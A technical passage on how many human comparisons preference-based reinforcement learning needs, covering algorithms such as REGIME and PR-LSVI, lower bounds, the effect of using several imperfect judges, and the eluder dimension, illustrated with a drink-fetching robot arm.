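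A long run of very uncertain choices is impossible, because each choice multiplies the determinant of Σ by 1 + u², where u is the uncertainty of the chosen pair. In the example, the determinant goes from 1 to 2, to 3 and to 4.1, which means multiplying by 2, 1.5 and 1.37. The determinant is the product of the matrix's Hd eigenvalues (d weights for each of H steps), and the sum of the eigenvalues grows by at most a fixed amount per choice. The determinant can therefore grow by a factor of at most (1 + N/(Hd))^(Hd). Taking logarithms shows that the squared uncertainties of all N choices add up to at most 2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd)). In the example, the three choices add up to 1.87, and the limit is 3.67. The uncertainty left at the end can't exceed the average, so

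U² ≤ 2Hd log(1 + N/(Hd)) / N.

No plan could improve on the greedy choice by more than a logarithmic factor. Without λ, the final squared uncertainties of the N measured differences always add up to Hd, so the largest is at least Hd/N.

For E, the proof uses a known result about maximum likelihood from a 2023 paper by Zhu, Jiao and Jordan. The squared errors that θ̂ makes on the N judged trajectory pairs add up to something of order

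κ²(Hd + log(1/δ)) + λHB²,

however large N is. More questions therefore make the average error per pair smaller. A lemma by Pacchiano and colleagues carries this over from the trajectories that the person saw to the expected features of the policies that produced them. It at most doubles the bound and adds a term of order H³dR²B² log(N/δ), which covers the unlucky samples.

If we ignore H and the norms, multiplying the bounds gives a squared loss of order κ²d²/N. Setting this equal to ε² gives N of order κ²d²/ε². One factor of d comes from the number of directions the questions must cover, and the other from the number of weights the answers must determine.

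The powers of H in the theorem look worse than they need to. With the smallest permitted λ, N grows like H⁵. Part of this arises because Zhan and colleagues replace the sum of the terms in E² by a larger product. Keeping the sum gives about

H²d²(κ² + H²B²R²)/ε².

If BR is about 1/H, which fits a total reward of at most 1 spread evenly over the steps, this is roughly κ²(Hd)²/ε², where Hd is the number of unknown weights. If the person's preferences are the same at every step, one set of d weights is enough, and the H² should disappear as well.

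The square on κ also seems avoidable. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a sharper bound on the error of the fitted weights, in which the sum of squared errors grows with κ instead of κ². Replacing the older result with this bound would reduce REGIME's count to about κd²/ε² without changing the algorithm.

### Why errors in the transitions cost the person nothing

When the transitions are unknown, the agent uses φ̂(π) instead of φ(π) to choose pairs and to plan. If the estimated transitions have an error of ε′ at each step, the estimated visiting probabilities after h steps are off by at most hε′ in total. Summed over the episode, this changes the estimated value of any policy by at most about BRH²ε′, whatever the person's weights are.

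The shift matters most in the matrix Σ̂, because the agent adds N slightly wrong differences to it. This raises the bound on E by about √N · BRH²ε′. The final bound multiplies E by U, which shrinks like √(Hd/N), so N cancels and the extra loss is about BRH²√(Hd) · ε′. This loss stays below ε if ε′ is of order ε/(BR√(H⁵d)), which is the condition in the theorem.

Only the exploration phase has to make ε′ small enough. If ε′ is too large, the agent runs more episodes before it chooses any pairs for the person to compare, and the person never sees these episodes.

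The number of episodes needed for exploration also follows from the condition. For tabular problems, REGIME can use the exploration method of Jin and colleagues, which estimates the value of every policy under every reward function to within ε after a number of episodes proportional to |S|²|A|/ε². The proof needs this guarantee because ⟨φ(π), v⟩ is the value of π under a reward with weights v. REGIME needs the estimate to be about √d times more accurate, which multiplies the number of episodes by d, making it proportional to |S|²|A|d/ε².

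### Counting the answers

LPbRL handles unknown transitions differently. When it picks a pair of policies, it adds to each pair's uncertainty a bonus for state-action pairs that the agent has rarely tried, which shrinks like one over the square root of the number of visits. It therefore runs some pairs mainly to learn how the environment works, and asks the person about them all the same. Without the horizon, the norms, constants and logarithms, Zhan and colleagues compare the two algorithms like this:

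| | Trajectory pairs, N_tra | Comparison queries, N_hum |
|---|---|---|
| Pacchiano and colleagues, LPbRL | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² |
| Zhan and colleagues, REGIME | (\|S\|²\|A\|d + κ²d²)/ε² | κ²d²/ε² |

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 features and a total reward of at most 1, κ is about 5.09. Then |S|²|A|d/ε² is 2 × 10⁸/ε² for LPbRL and κ²d²/ε² is about 10⁴/ε² for REGIME, so LPbRL needs about 20,000 times as many answers at any ε. With ε = 0.1 and four seconds per answer, the formulas give about 2,500 years of answering for LPbRL and 48 days for REGIME. A hundred people working in parallel could finish REGIME's comparisons in about 12 hours each, whereas LPbRL's questions must be asked one after another. The table omits factors such as powers of H, which could easily turn 48 days into decades, so only the ratio is very informative.

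With known transitions, LPbRL has a regret of order κd√T, which converts to κ²d²/ε² rounds. REGIME needs the same number of human answers, so not knowing the transitions does not increase the human effort, up to the omitted factors.

Several things weaken the comparison.

- LPbRL solves a somewhat harder problem. Pacchiano and colleagues allow trajectory features that aren't sums over steps, such as whether the arm hit the pan at least once, and then the best policy may have to remember what has happened so far. REGIME assumes that rewards add up step by step.
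- The equal entries for N_tra leave out the second term in the bound of Jin and colleagues, which is proportional to |S|⁴|A|/ε. At the accuracy REGIME requires, it becomes |S|⁴|A|√d/ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.1, that is about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ episodes, against 2 × 10¹⁰ from the term in the table. The table's term dominates only when ε is below about 5 × 10⁻⁶. An exploration method without such a term, like the one in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, should solve this problem, which in any case affects only the agent's episodes.
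- The saving depends on a simple reward. If every state-action pair has its own unrelated reward, then d = |S||A| = 10,000. The transition term is 10¹¹ and the reward term 2.6 × 10⁹, so REGIME saves a factor of about 40 instead of 20,000. A larger reward scale shrinks it further. With total rewards up to 3, κ is about 22, and the factor falls to about 3. In this unstructured case, PEPS can need far fewer answers than REGIME. Its count grows like |S||A| instead of |S|²|A|², though under stronger assumptions about how people compare policies.

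Later papers don't always keep the two counts apart. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give REGIME's bound as (|S|²|A|d + κ²d²)/ε², which is N_tra, and list it alongside another method's number of queries and their own algorithm's κd³/ε² rounds. Reading N_tra as the number of human answers overstates how many REGIME needs by a factor of thousands. Ignoring constants, REGIME needs κ²d²/ε² answers, which is fewer than κd³/ε² whenever κ is less than d. With κ = 5.09 and d = 20, REGIME needs about 10,000/ε² answers and their algorithm about 41,000/ε². Their count also leaves out the episodes used by the reinforcement learning algorithm they call in every round, so it doesn't measure environment samples.

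### Environments too large for a table

The oracle in step 1 also exists for low-rank Markov decision processes, whose transitions are linear in features that the agent must learn. It's a poor fit for linear Markov decision processes, in which the features are known but μ_h can be any set of d functions over the states. Estimating those functions directly can make the bound depend on |S| again, and |S| is infinite when the states are joint angles.

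Zhan and colleagues avoid this with a second algorithm, REGIME-lin, which never estimates the transitions. REGIME uses P̂ only to compute expected features, and these can be computed as policy values instead. The expected j-th feature of π at step h is the value of π under an artificial reward that equals the j-th feature at step h and 0 at every other step. The agent can find this value by policy evaluation, working backwards from the last step and fitting a linear function to the observed outcomes at each step.

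REGIME-lin therefore starts by running K exploratory episodes, with a bonus for uncertain feature directions as its only reward. From these episodes it evaluates the Hd artificial rewards for every policy in Π, and the results form φ̂(π). The greedy choice, the questions and the fitting are the same as before. The total number of trajectory pairs is K + N, with

K of order d⁵ log N_Π/ε² and N of order κ²d²/ε²,

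where N_Π is the covering number of Π, the number of policies needed so that every policy in Π lies close to one of them. Neither K nor N depends on |S|, so the count of human answers stays at κ²d²/ε². Zhan and colleagues describe REGIME-lin as the first algorithm for learning from comparisons with such a guarantee in linear Markov decision processes.

The exploration method, adapted from a 2020 reward-free algorithm, contributes a factor of d³ to K, and the required accuracy contributes the other d². Errors in individual features add up across all d features, so each has to be accurate to about ε/d. The algorithm of Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues uses only d²/ε² episodes for reward-free exploration in the same kind of environment. But it guarantees a near-optimal policy for each reward, while REGIME-lin needs accurate expected features for every policy in Π, including bad ones.

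The policy set matters here in a way it didn't for REGIME, because log N_Π appears in K. Zhan and colleagues suggest policies that choose action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(⟨ζ_h, φ_h(s, a)⟩), where ζ_h is a list of d numbers for each step. If the limit on the size of ζ_h is large enough, the best policy of this form is within ε of the best policy of any kind, so the final policy is within 2ε of the overall best. For this set, log N_Π is at most Hd times a logarithm, which raises the power of d in K to six. The logarithm adds another factor of H, because the proof needs a covering that gets exponentially finer as H grows.

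With d = 20, d⁶ is 6.4 × 10⁷, less than the 2 × 10⁸ in the tabular example. But a linear Markov decision process may need many more features, and with 100 of them d⁶ is 10¹². The larger d also raises the number of human answers from 10,000/ε² to about 260,000/ε², even if the person's preferences depend on only eight quantities. The method doesn't seem to require these extra answers. If the eight quantities are linear in the 100 features, the agent can evaluate their expected values in the same way and make the greedy choice using only those eight.

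### One set of trajectories for several people

Because REGIME collects its trajectories before anyone expresses a preference, the same trajectories can serve many reward functions. Zhan and colleagues point this out for problems with several tasks, and it also applies to several people. Suppose a manufacturer sells the robot arm to 50 households that want different things from it. The agent explores once, and each household judges the same N pairs. The manufacturer then fits 50 sets of weights and computes 50 policies from the same φ̂. To guarantee all 50 results at once, log(1/δ) in the theorem becomes log(50/δ), so the number of trajectories barely grows. With LPbRL, the agent would have to repeat the whole coupled loop for each household, because the pairs it runs depend on that household's answers.

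Human effort doesn't shrink this way. Fifty households give 50 times as many answers as one, since REGIME learns nothing about one household's taste from another's. The agent also can't adapt its questions to earlier answers. Even if a household's first hundred answers show that it can't stand collisions, it still has to judge every remaining pair in which both policies hit the pan, whereas LPbRL would have discarded those policies.

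All the households' rewards must also be linear in the features the designer chose beforehand. If some households care about spills and φ has no entry for spills, the greedy choice of pairs does not take spilling into account. The manufacturer can add the feature later and refit, because the stored trajectories contain every state and action. But the agent planned its comparisons without that feature, so the stored pairs may hardly vary in it, and the guarantee does not cover the new feature.

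## What is the smallest number of comparisons that can suffice?

REGIME needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² comparisons, but another algorithm might need far fewer. We can construct a problem in which each comparison gives little information, and let the agent know the transitions, run unlimited episodes without feedback, and choose each comparison after seeing the results of earlier ones. The number of comparisons the agent still needs is a lower bound for every algorithm.

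### One choice

Suppose the robot arm has only two policies. One always brings juice and the other always brings milk, and their trajectories are otherwise the same. The person is either a juice lover, who values juice more than milk by g, or a milk lover, who values milk more than juice by g. Let g be slightly more than 2ε.

No policy is ε-optimal for both types. A policy that brings juice with probability p loses (1 − p)g with a juice lover and pg with a milk lover. The two losses add up to g, which is more than 2ε, so at least one is larger than ε. (If g were exactly 2ε, flipping a coin would lose only ε with either type.) An agent that reliably outputs an ε-optimal policy must therefore find out which type it is serving.

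Its only useful question is whether the person prefers the juice trajectory or the milk trajectory. For ε = 0.1, a juice lover picks juice about 55% of the time and a milk lover about 45%. Each "juice" answer multiplies the odds that the person is a juice lover by e^g, and each "milk" answer divides them by e^g. With a juice lover, the logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

g·σ(g) − g·(1 − σ(g)) = g·tanh(g/2) ≈ g²/2 ≈ 2ε²

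per answer. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers of the two types. It measures how much evidence one observation provides for telling two hypotheses apart.

Divergences add up from question to question, even when the agent chooses its questions adaptively. To be wrong with probability at most δ for either type, the agent needs a total divergence of at least (1 − 2δ)·log((1 − δ)/δ), which is never less than log(1/(2.4δ)). Hence

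N_hum ≥ log(1/(2.4δ)) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 106 comparisons, and the unsimplified expressions give 133. An agent that keeps asking until one drink leads by 15 answers comes close to that, asking 136 questions on average and picking the wrong type 4.7% of the time. An agent that has to fix the number of questions in advance, as REGIME does, needs about 270.

At four seconds per answer, 133 comparisons take nine minutes. For ε = 0.01, choosing between the two drinks takes about 13,000 comparisons, or 15 hours. More practice in the environment doesn't help, because the agent already knows everything about the environment.

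Some problems with the same difference in value are much easier. Suppose the arm grips the carton in only one episode in ten and otherwise brings nothing, and the drinks differ by 2 in reward instead of 0.2. The values of the two policies still differ by 0.2. But the agent can run about 20 unjudged episodes, until it has one trajectory that ends with juice and one that ends with milk, and ask only about those two. Each answer is right 88% of the time, so the majority of three answers is right 96% of the time. An agent that asked about every pair it ran would spend four out of five questions on pairs in which both trajectories end with nothing. Separate exploration saves questions in this example even though the agent already knew the transitions. The lower bound describes the hardest problems, where no trajectory shows the difference more clearly than any other.

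### Many choices

With d unknown weights, the number of comparisons depends on how many of them matter in a single episode.

In the first case, each episode takes place at one of d meals, chosen at random, and the person's taste in drinks at one meal has no connection with their taste at any other. At every meal the preferred drink is worth 8ε more than the other one. If the agent picks the wrong drink at a quarter of the meals, it loses 2ε on average. An answer about breakfast provides a divergence of at most 32ε² between the two possible tastes at breakfast, and nothing about dinner. (Comparing a breakfast with a dinner provides only a quarter as much about each.) While the divergence for a meal is at most 1/2, the agent gets that meal wrong at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two tastes. To do better across all meals, it needs more than

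d / (64ε²)

comparisons. The argument works for any δ below 1/8, since the loss is never more than 8ε and a small chance of failure can't hide an average loss of 2ε. The constant 64 is crude, but the order d/ε² is not an artefact of the proof, because an agent can settle each meal separately with on the order of 1/ε² questions, up to logarithms.

In the second case, the arm makes d choices in every episode, such as which drink, which glass and whether to add a straw. The total at stake is still 8ε, so each choice is worth only Δ = 8ε/d. One question can now compare two trajectories that differ in all d choices, and its answer provides evidence about all of them at once. But the evidence about any single choice is at most Δ²/2 = 32ε²/d², since changing the person's taste in one respect barely changes the probability of the answer. The same threshold of 1/2 gives

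N_hum ≥ d² / (64ε²).

For d = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is 625 comparisons, or about 42 minutes of answering. If the person's weights differ from step to step, there are Hd weights, so with 20 steps the bound rises to 250,000 comparisons, or nearly 12 days of answering.

The d² in REGIME's count is therefore necessary in the worst case. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a lower bound on episodes in linear problems that also scales with d². However, the second construction needs 2^d policies, one for every combination of choices. With a short list of candidate policies, a count closer to d/ε² may be enough. The theorem of Zhan and colleagues gives κ²d²/ε² regardless of the list's length, so REGIME may use more comparisons than necessary when the list is short.

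Apart from constants, logarithms and the treatment of the horizon, the two bounds differ by a factor of κ². The total reward in the second construction is at most 8ε, so κ is close to its minimum of 4 when ε is small, and the argument can't show whether the number of comparisons has to grow with κ. For d = 20, ε = 0.1 and rewards up to 1, REGIME's formula gives about a million comparisons, while the lower bound gives 625. A factor of 26 in this gap comes from κ², and the remaining factor of 64 comes from the constant in the lower bound.

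Neither bound contains |S| or |A|. Separation can thus make the number of comparisons independent of the environment's size, but it can't remove the 1/ε² dependence. The constructions use a person who is almost indifferent between competing policies, and the 1/ε² can disappear under an assumption that rules this out.

### When mistakes during learning count

An agent already working in someone's kitchen also needs low regret. It could ask questions in only some rounds, but it would then choose actions with less information.

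*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on this saving for contextual dueling bandits, which are one-step problems. In each of T rounds, the learner sees a situation, picks two actions and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. Both actions count towards its regret whether or not it asks. For any algorithm that keeps its expected regret within O(√A·T^(1−β)) on every problem, where A is the number of actions and β is positive, there is a problem on which it makes Ω(T^(2β)) comparisons on average. β can't usefully exceed 1/2, because every algorithm has regret of at least order √(AT) on some problem, even if it asks in every round.

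The proof uses two problems again, but this time the evidence lies in how the algorithm behaves.

1. In the first problem, one action is the best and all others are worse by Δ. Pick one of the worse actions and call it a†.
2. The second problem is the same, except that the reward of a† is higher by 2Δ, which makes it the best action by a margin of Δ.
3. Playing a† in more than half of the rounds costs at least TΔ/2 in the first problem. Playing it in half of the rounds or fewer costs at least TΔ/2 in the second.
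4. The algorithm has low regret on both problems, so it must usually play a† rarely in the first and often in the second. With Δ = 40√A·T^(−β) and a regret of at most √A·T^(1−β), the probabilities of the two wrong behaviours add up to at most 0.1.
5. The algorithm can only behave so differently if its observations differ, and they differ only in rounds where it plays a† and also asks. Each of these rounds provides a divergence of order Δ², so it needs on the order of 1/Δ² of them.
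6. The same holds for each of the other worse actions, which makes A/Δ² questions in total. With the chosen Δ, the number of actions cancels and T^(2β) remains.

(One inequality in the printed proof is too strong, but the correct version changes only the constants.)

Sekhari and colleagues carry out these steps for an ordinary bandit, in which the learner plays one action at a time and can query its reward, which is 0 or 1. They then show that any dueling algorithm could solve the ordinary problem. The learner plays the two actions that the dueling algorithm proposes, queries both rewards, and reports the action with the higher reward as the winner, flipping a coin if they are equal. Action a then wins with probability (1 + r_a − r_b)/2, where r_a and r_b are the average rewards. This probability is linear in the difference of average rewards. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model uses a curve instead,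 but the curve is nearly straight for the small differences that the lower bound concerns.

The trade-off is the 1/ε² law in another form. A regret of T^(1−β) over T rounds means an average shortfall of ε = T^(−β) per round, and T^(2β) is 1/ε². The step from 1/ε² questions to low regret isn't automatic, though, because the rounds in which the agent learns may themselves be bad ones. Suppose an agent uses its first 1/ε² rounds purely to explore and ask questions, and then runs the resulting policy until the end. Counting only powers of T, its regret is at most

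1/ε² + εT = T^(2β) + T^(1−β).

The second term is larger when β is at most 1/3. An agent can therefore explore first, request comparisons afterwards, and still meet the lower bound if its regret is allowed to be of order T^(2/3) or more. For lower regret, exploring first uses too many rounds on poor policies, so the agent has to learn from policies that are already close to optimal.

The following table leaves out all factors except T.

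| T = 1,000,000 | Average shortfall per round | Regret, T^(1−β) | Comparisons, T^(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1/4 | 0.032 | 31,600 | 1,000 |
| β = 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| β = 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The agent asks the person for a comparison once in a thousand rounds when β = 1/4, but in a constant fraction of all rounds when β = 1/2, which eliminates the saving.

These are worst cases over all problems. On a single problem where the best action leads by a fixed margin Δ, far fewer comparisons can suffice. AURORA, an algorithm by Sekhari and colleagues, keeps every preference function consistent with the answers so far and lists the action that each function ranks highest in the current situation. If the list contains one action, AURORA plays it without asking for a comparison. Otherwise it plays two actions from the list and asks for a comparison between them. It uses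 on the order of min(T, 1/Δ²) comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the number of actions and the complexity of the function class.

Even then, an algorithm can't permanently stop asking for comparisons if it is to have very low regret on every problem, because only occasional checks can distinguish a bad action from one it has underestimated. Sekhari and colleagues show that if its regret on every problem eventually grows more slowly than any power of T, its number of comparisons must grow at least in proportion to (A/Δ²)·log T. With ten actions, a margin of 0.1 and average rewards between 0.2 and 0.8, their ordinary-bandit bound is about 180·log T in the long run, so it rises by about 1,240 comparisons between a thousand rounds and a million.

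For problems with several steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step, and the expert compares single actions instead of trajectories. The expert judges each action by the reward that would follow if the expert took over afterwards. Regret and the number of comparisons both grow by a factor of H, the number of steps. The learner can outperform the expert because it can pick the best action at each step, even where the expert would not have.

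### Deciding after the episode whether to ask

Wu and Sun also request comparisons only when in doubt, but they compare whole trajectories. Their algorithm, PR-LSVI, works in linear Markov decision processes. Each round goes as follows.

1. The agent fits the reward weights to all answers so far. It then adds random Gaussian noise to them, with more noise in directions that the judged pairs have measured poorly.
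2. It works backwards from the last step to estimate the value of each action. It adds noise here too, and takes the policy that looks best under these noisy estimates.
3. It runs this policy for one episode and the previous round's policy for another.
4. It draws pairs of reward models from the noisy distribution in step 1 and measures how much they disagree, on average, about the difference in reward between the two trajectories.
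5. If the average disagreement is more than a threshold ε, the agent asks the person to compare the trajectories. Otherwise it moves on.

The noise makes the agent explore, because actions with uncertain value sometimes look better than they are. The agent learns about the transitions in every round, whether or not it asks for a comparison. N_tra is therefore T, while N_hum depends on how often the rule in step 5 applies. As in the coupled loop, the person has to be available on demand.

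Drawing one trajectory from the current policy and one from the previous policy also has a practical advantage over drawing both from the same policy. As a policy becomes more deterministic, its trajectories become more alike, and a person's comparison of two nearly identical trajectories provides almost no information. Wu and Sun cite Christiano and colleagues as an example of drawing both from the same policy.

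The rule in step 5 is closely related to REGIME. The average disagreement between two independent Gaussian draws is (2/√π)·σ_r·‖x‖, where x is the difference between the trajectories' features and σ_r sets the size of the noise. The norm ‖x‖ is calculated from the pairs that the person has judged, and REGIME uses the same norm to choose pairs. REGIME looks for the pairs with the largest norm, whereas PR-LSVI takes the pairs that its policies happen to produce and requests a comparison whenever the norm is large enough.

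Suppose T is a million, β = 1/4 and σ_r = 1, so the threshold is T^(−1/4) ≈ 0.032. Suppose also that in every pair of trajectories, one delivers the drink and hits the pan, and the other does neither. The squared norm of x = (1, 1) starts at 2 and falls to 2/(1 + 2n) after n answers. The average disagreement falls below the threshold after about 1,270 questions, and the agent asks nothing in the remaining rounds, roughly 998,730 of them. It would start asking again if a new policy produced a pair that differed in another direction, such as a delivered drink without a collision.

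Wu and Sun prove that, with high probability and up to logarithms,

regret ≤ ε·T·√d + √T·d³H^(5/2)γ + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³,

comparisons ≤ d⁴γ⁴/ε²,

where γ = √(κ + B²) and B bounds the length of the weight vector. The first term in the regret is the price of the questions that the agent skips, because each round without a question can cost it about ε√d. With ε = T^(−β) and only the powers of T kept, this gives regret T^(1−β) and T^(2β) comparisons, for any β up to 1/2. This matches the lower bound of Sekhari and colleagues, which applies here because a one-step problem is a special case. Unlike the design that explores first, PR-LSVI also meets the bound when β is between 1/3 and 1/2. A second algorithm in the same paper, PbTS, has the same trade-off for rewards that aren't linear.

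The bounds match only in their dependence on T. Wu and Sun say that the dependence on d and H can be loose, and a sample calculation supports this. With eight features, total rewards up to 1 and B = 1, γ² is about 6.1. For a million rounds and β = 1/4, the bound on comparisons is then 1.5 × 10⁸. This is 150 times the number of rounds, so the bound is uninformative, since the agent requests at most one comparison per round. With 20 steps, the last term of the regret bound is about 10¹⁶, so the regret guarantee is also uninformative until the agent has run that many rounds.

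Part of this looks like an artefact of the analysis. Every pair that triggers a question has a squared norm of at least about 0.79·ε²/σ_r², and the determinant argument from REGIME's proof limits the sum of these squared norms to about 2d, up to a logarithm. The number of questions is therefore at most of order d·σ_r²/ε². Wu and Sun set σ_r to order γ√d, which gives d²γ²/ε² in place of d⁴γ⁴/ε². In the example, this lowers the bound from 1.5 × 10⁸ to 390,000, before constants and logarithms. The new bound also matches the d² dependence of the lower bound for ε-optimality. The regret bound cannot be improved as easily.

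### Several judges for each pair

An agent's trainer may ask several judges, human or automated, to compare the same pair of trajectories. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this helps when the judges are imperfect. In each of K episodes, the agent runs its policy once and a fixed reference policy once, and M judges each compare the two trajectories. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's trajectory with some probability p*. A real judge's probability may differ from p* in ways that depend on the past, but the differences over all K episodes add up to at most ω. Regret here is the shortfall in the probability that an ideal judge prefers the agent's trajectory to the reference policy's.

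Shi and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order

max(√(K/M), ω)

on some problem, up to logarithms, and never more than K. The two terms come from two separate constructions.

The first term comes from a case with perfect judges and d actions, where one action beats the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ and the others with probability 1/2. M answers provide M times the divergence of a single answer, so the agent can detect a Δ that is smaller by a factor of √M. The hardest Δ is of order √(d/(MK)), which gives regret of order √(dK/M). The paper also gives a version with an additional factor of √H, but only sketches the argument.

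Extra judges reduce the number of episodes but not the total number of answers. The average shortfall per episode is √(d/(MK)), where MK is the number of answers. To reduce it to ε, the agent needs MK = d/ε², the same count as in the example with d meals. The bound is the same whether one judge answers about a million pairs or a hundred judges answer about 10,000 pairs each, but the second arrangement takes much less time and is useful if episodes are expensive or bad episodes do harm.

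The second term comes from a problem with two actions. One beats the reference with probability 1/2 + Δ, where Δ = ω/K, and the other with probability 1/2. The judges always answer as if flipping a fair coin. Their error is Δ in each episode where the agent picks the better action and zero otherwise, so their total error over K episodes stays within the limit ω. The answers contain no information about which action is better, so the agent is wrong half the time and its regret is ω/2. Adding judges doesn't reduce the regret, because they all make the same error.

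Even a small shared bias can make the second term as large as the first. With 10,000 episodes and 100 judges, √(K/M) is 10, and ω reaches 10 when the judges' probabilities are off by 0.001 on average. Ignoring constants, a shared bias of that size is enough to make adding more judges pointless. Shi and colleagues assume that judges answer independently once they have seen a pair. People who have read the same instructions may well share a bias larger than 0.001.

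Ignoring the bias can make the damage worse. Shi and colleagues show that an agent that pools all answers as if they were unbiased, and then explores with standard confidence bounds, can have regret of order ω√K. In the example with ω = 10, this is 1,000, while the two unavoidable terms add up to about 20. Their algorithm gives less weight to answers about pairs on which it was very uncertain at the time. With linear rewards and known transitions, its regret is of order d_T·(√(K/M) + ω), where d_T is the number of trajectory features. This matches the lower bound in K, M and ω.

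If the agent also has to learn the transitions, the regret bound becomes

d_T·√(K/M) + ω·(d_T + H·d_P) + √(H²·d_P³·K),

where d_P is the number of features that describe the transitions. The last term doesn't contain M. A hundred judges who watch the arm reach for a carton give a hundred opinions about what happened, but the carton slips or doesn't slip only once. The agent records one next state for each action it takes, regardless of how many people watch.

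With a million episodes, 20 steps and eight features of each kind, the last term is about 450,000. The first is 8,000 with one judge and 800 with a hundred, so the extra 99 judges lower the total by less than 2% and require 99 million more answers. The rate √(K/M) + ω in the paper's abstract therefore describes the regret only when the agent knows the transitions or the environment is very easy to learn.

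## How many comparisons are needed when the reward is not linear?

The comparison bounds for REGIME and PR-LSVI contain d, the number of weights in a linear reward. But a person may want the arm to move quickly with a cold drink and slowly with a hot one, or may not mind its speed until it passes some limit. No weighted sum of speed, temperature and height can express these preferences. The designer can instead specify a class of candidate reward functions, such as all functions that a neural network of a given size can compute, and assume that the person's reward belongs to it. The number of comparisons then depends on how much the answers about some trajectories reveal about the others, which the eluder dimension measures.

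### The eluder dimension

Let F be a class of functions that assign a number to each input x. An input x is ε-dependent on the inputs x₁, …, xₙ if every two functions f and f′ in F with

√( Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them, which means that two functions in the class nearly agree on x₁, …, xₙ and still differ by more than ε at x.

The ε-eluder dimension, dim(F, ε), is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it. Allowing ε′ to exceed ε ensures that the dimension never falls as ε shrinks.

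Russo and Van Roy introduced the concept, and their *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) compares it with linear independence. If F contains all linear functions and ε is 0, the two are the same, because linear functions that agree on some vectors also agree on every linear combination of them. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), lecture notes by Foster and Rakhlin, describes the dimension as the number of times a new input can surprise a learner who has estimated the function well on all earlier inputs.

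A small class shows how to compute it. The arm can bring juice, milk, water or tea, and the person values one of these at 1 and the others at 0. F contains four functions, one for each possible favourite. In this example, ε = 0.5.

- Juice is independent of the empty sequence, because the juice function and the milk function differ by 1 on juice.
- Milk is independent of juice. The milk function and the water function both give juice 0, but they differ by 1 on milk.
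- Water is independent of juice and milk, because the water function and the tea function give 0 to both and differ on water.
- Tea depends on the other three. Any two different functions in F already differ by 1 on juice, milk or water.

By symmetry, the order of the drinks doesn't matter. A larger ε′ doesn't allow a longer sequence. No two values differ by more than 1, so ε′ has to stay below 1. Two functions then count as nearly equal on earlier drinks only if they agree on them exactly. The dimension is therefore 3.

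Now suppose that the person gives a drink either one point or none for being sweet, and either one point or none for being cold. The juice is sweet and cold, the tea is sweet but not cold, the water is cold but not sweet, and the milk is neither. There are again four functions on four drinks, but the value of tea reveals the weight of sweetness and the value of water reveals the weight of coldness, so the agent then knows the value of every drink. Starting with juice doesn't produce a longer sequence, so the dimension is 2. With 1,000 drinks, the first class has dimension 999, while the second still has dimension 2.

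### Linear classes

For linear functions with d weights, the determinant argument from REGIME's proof bounds the dimension. Suppose the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the weight vectors length at most B. If x is ε′-independent of the earlier vectors xᵢ, then there are two weight vectors whose difference v satisfies Σᵢ⟨v, xᵢ⟩² ≤ ε′² and |⟨v, x⟩| > ε′. Let Λ = λI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ with λ = ε′²/(4B²). Since v has length at most 2B, vᵀΛv is at most 2ε′². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

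ε′² < ⟨v, x⟩² ≤ (vᵀΛv)(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) ≤ 2ε′² · xᵀΛ⁻¹x,

so xᵀΛ⁻¹x is more than ½, and adding x multiplies the determinant of Λ by more than 1.5. After n inputs the determinant has grown by a factor of at least 1.5ⁿ. As in REGIME's proof, the eigenvalues limit this growth to a factor of (1 + 4B²n/(dε′²))^d. Hence

n ≤ d · log(1 + 4B²n/(dε²)) / log 1.5.

With d = 8 and B = 1, this allows at most about 180 inputs for ε = 0.1 and about 279 for ε = 0.01. The dimension of a linear class is therefore of order d, up to a factor logarithmic in 1/ε.

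*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014), by Osband and Van Roy, reports that for several standard classes, including linear and generalized linear functions, the eluder dimension scales comparably with traditional measures of dimension. Generalized linear functions pass a linear function through a fixed increasing curve. Chen and colleagues give a bound of order d·ρ² for them, again up to logarithms, where ρ is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. The Bradley–Terry–Luce probabilities are generalized linear, with ρ = κ/4, so ρ² is about 1.6 for total rewards up to 1 and about 31 for total rewards up to 3.

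### Why a cautious agent soon stops asking

Suppose an agent sees one input after another and may ask for a noisy measurement of the unknown function at each. It keeps the set of all functions that fit the answers so far. A function stays in the set if its squared differences from the best fit, summed over the inputs the agent has asked about, come to at most β². We call β the radius of the set. The agent asks about a new input only if two functions in the set differ by more than ε there. The claim is that it asks fewer than

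(4β²/ε² + 1) · dim(F, ε)

questions, however many inputs it sees. The proof has two steps.

**Each new question depends on few groups of earlier ones.** When the agent asks about x, two functions f and f′ in its set differ by more than ε at x. If x is ε-dependent on a group of earlier questions, then by the definition of dependence, the squared differences between f and f′ over that group add up to more than ε². If there are K such groups with no question in common, the total over all of them exceeds Kε². But f and f′ both lie within β of the best fit, so they lie within 2β of each other, and their squared differences over all earlier questions add up to at most 4β². Hence K < 4β²/ε².

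**In a long enough list of questions, some question depends on many separate groups of earlier ones.** To see this, we go through the questions in order and put each into one of K bins where it is ε-independent of the questions already there. By the definition of the eluder dimension, no bin can hold more than dim(F, ε) questions. If there are more than K·dim(F, ε) questions, some question will therefore fit in no bin, which means that it depends on all K groups.

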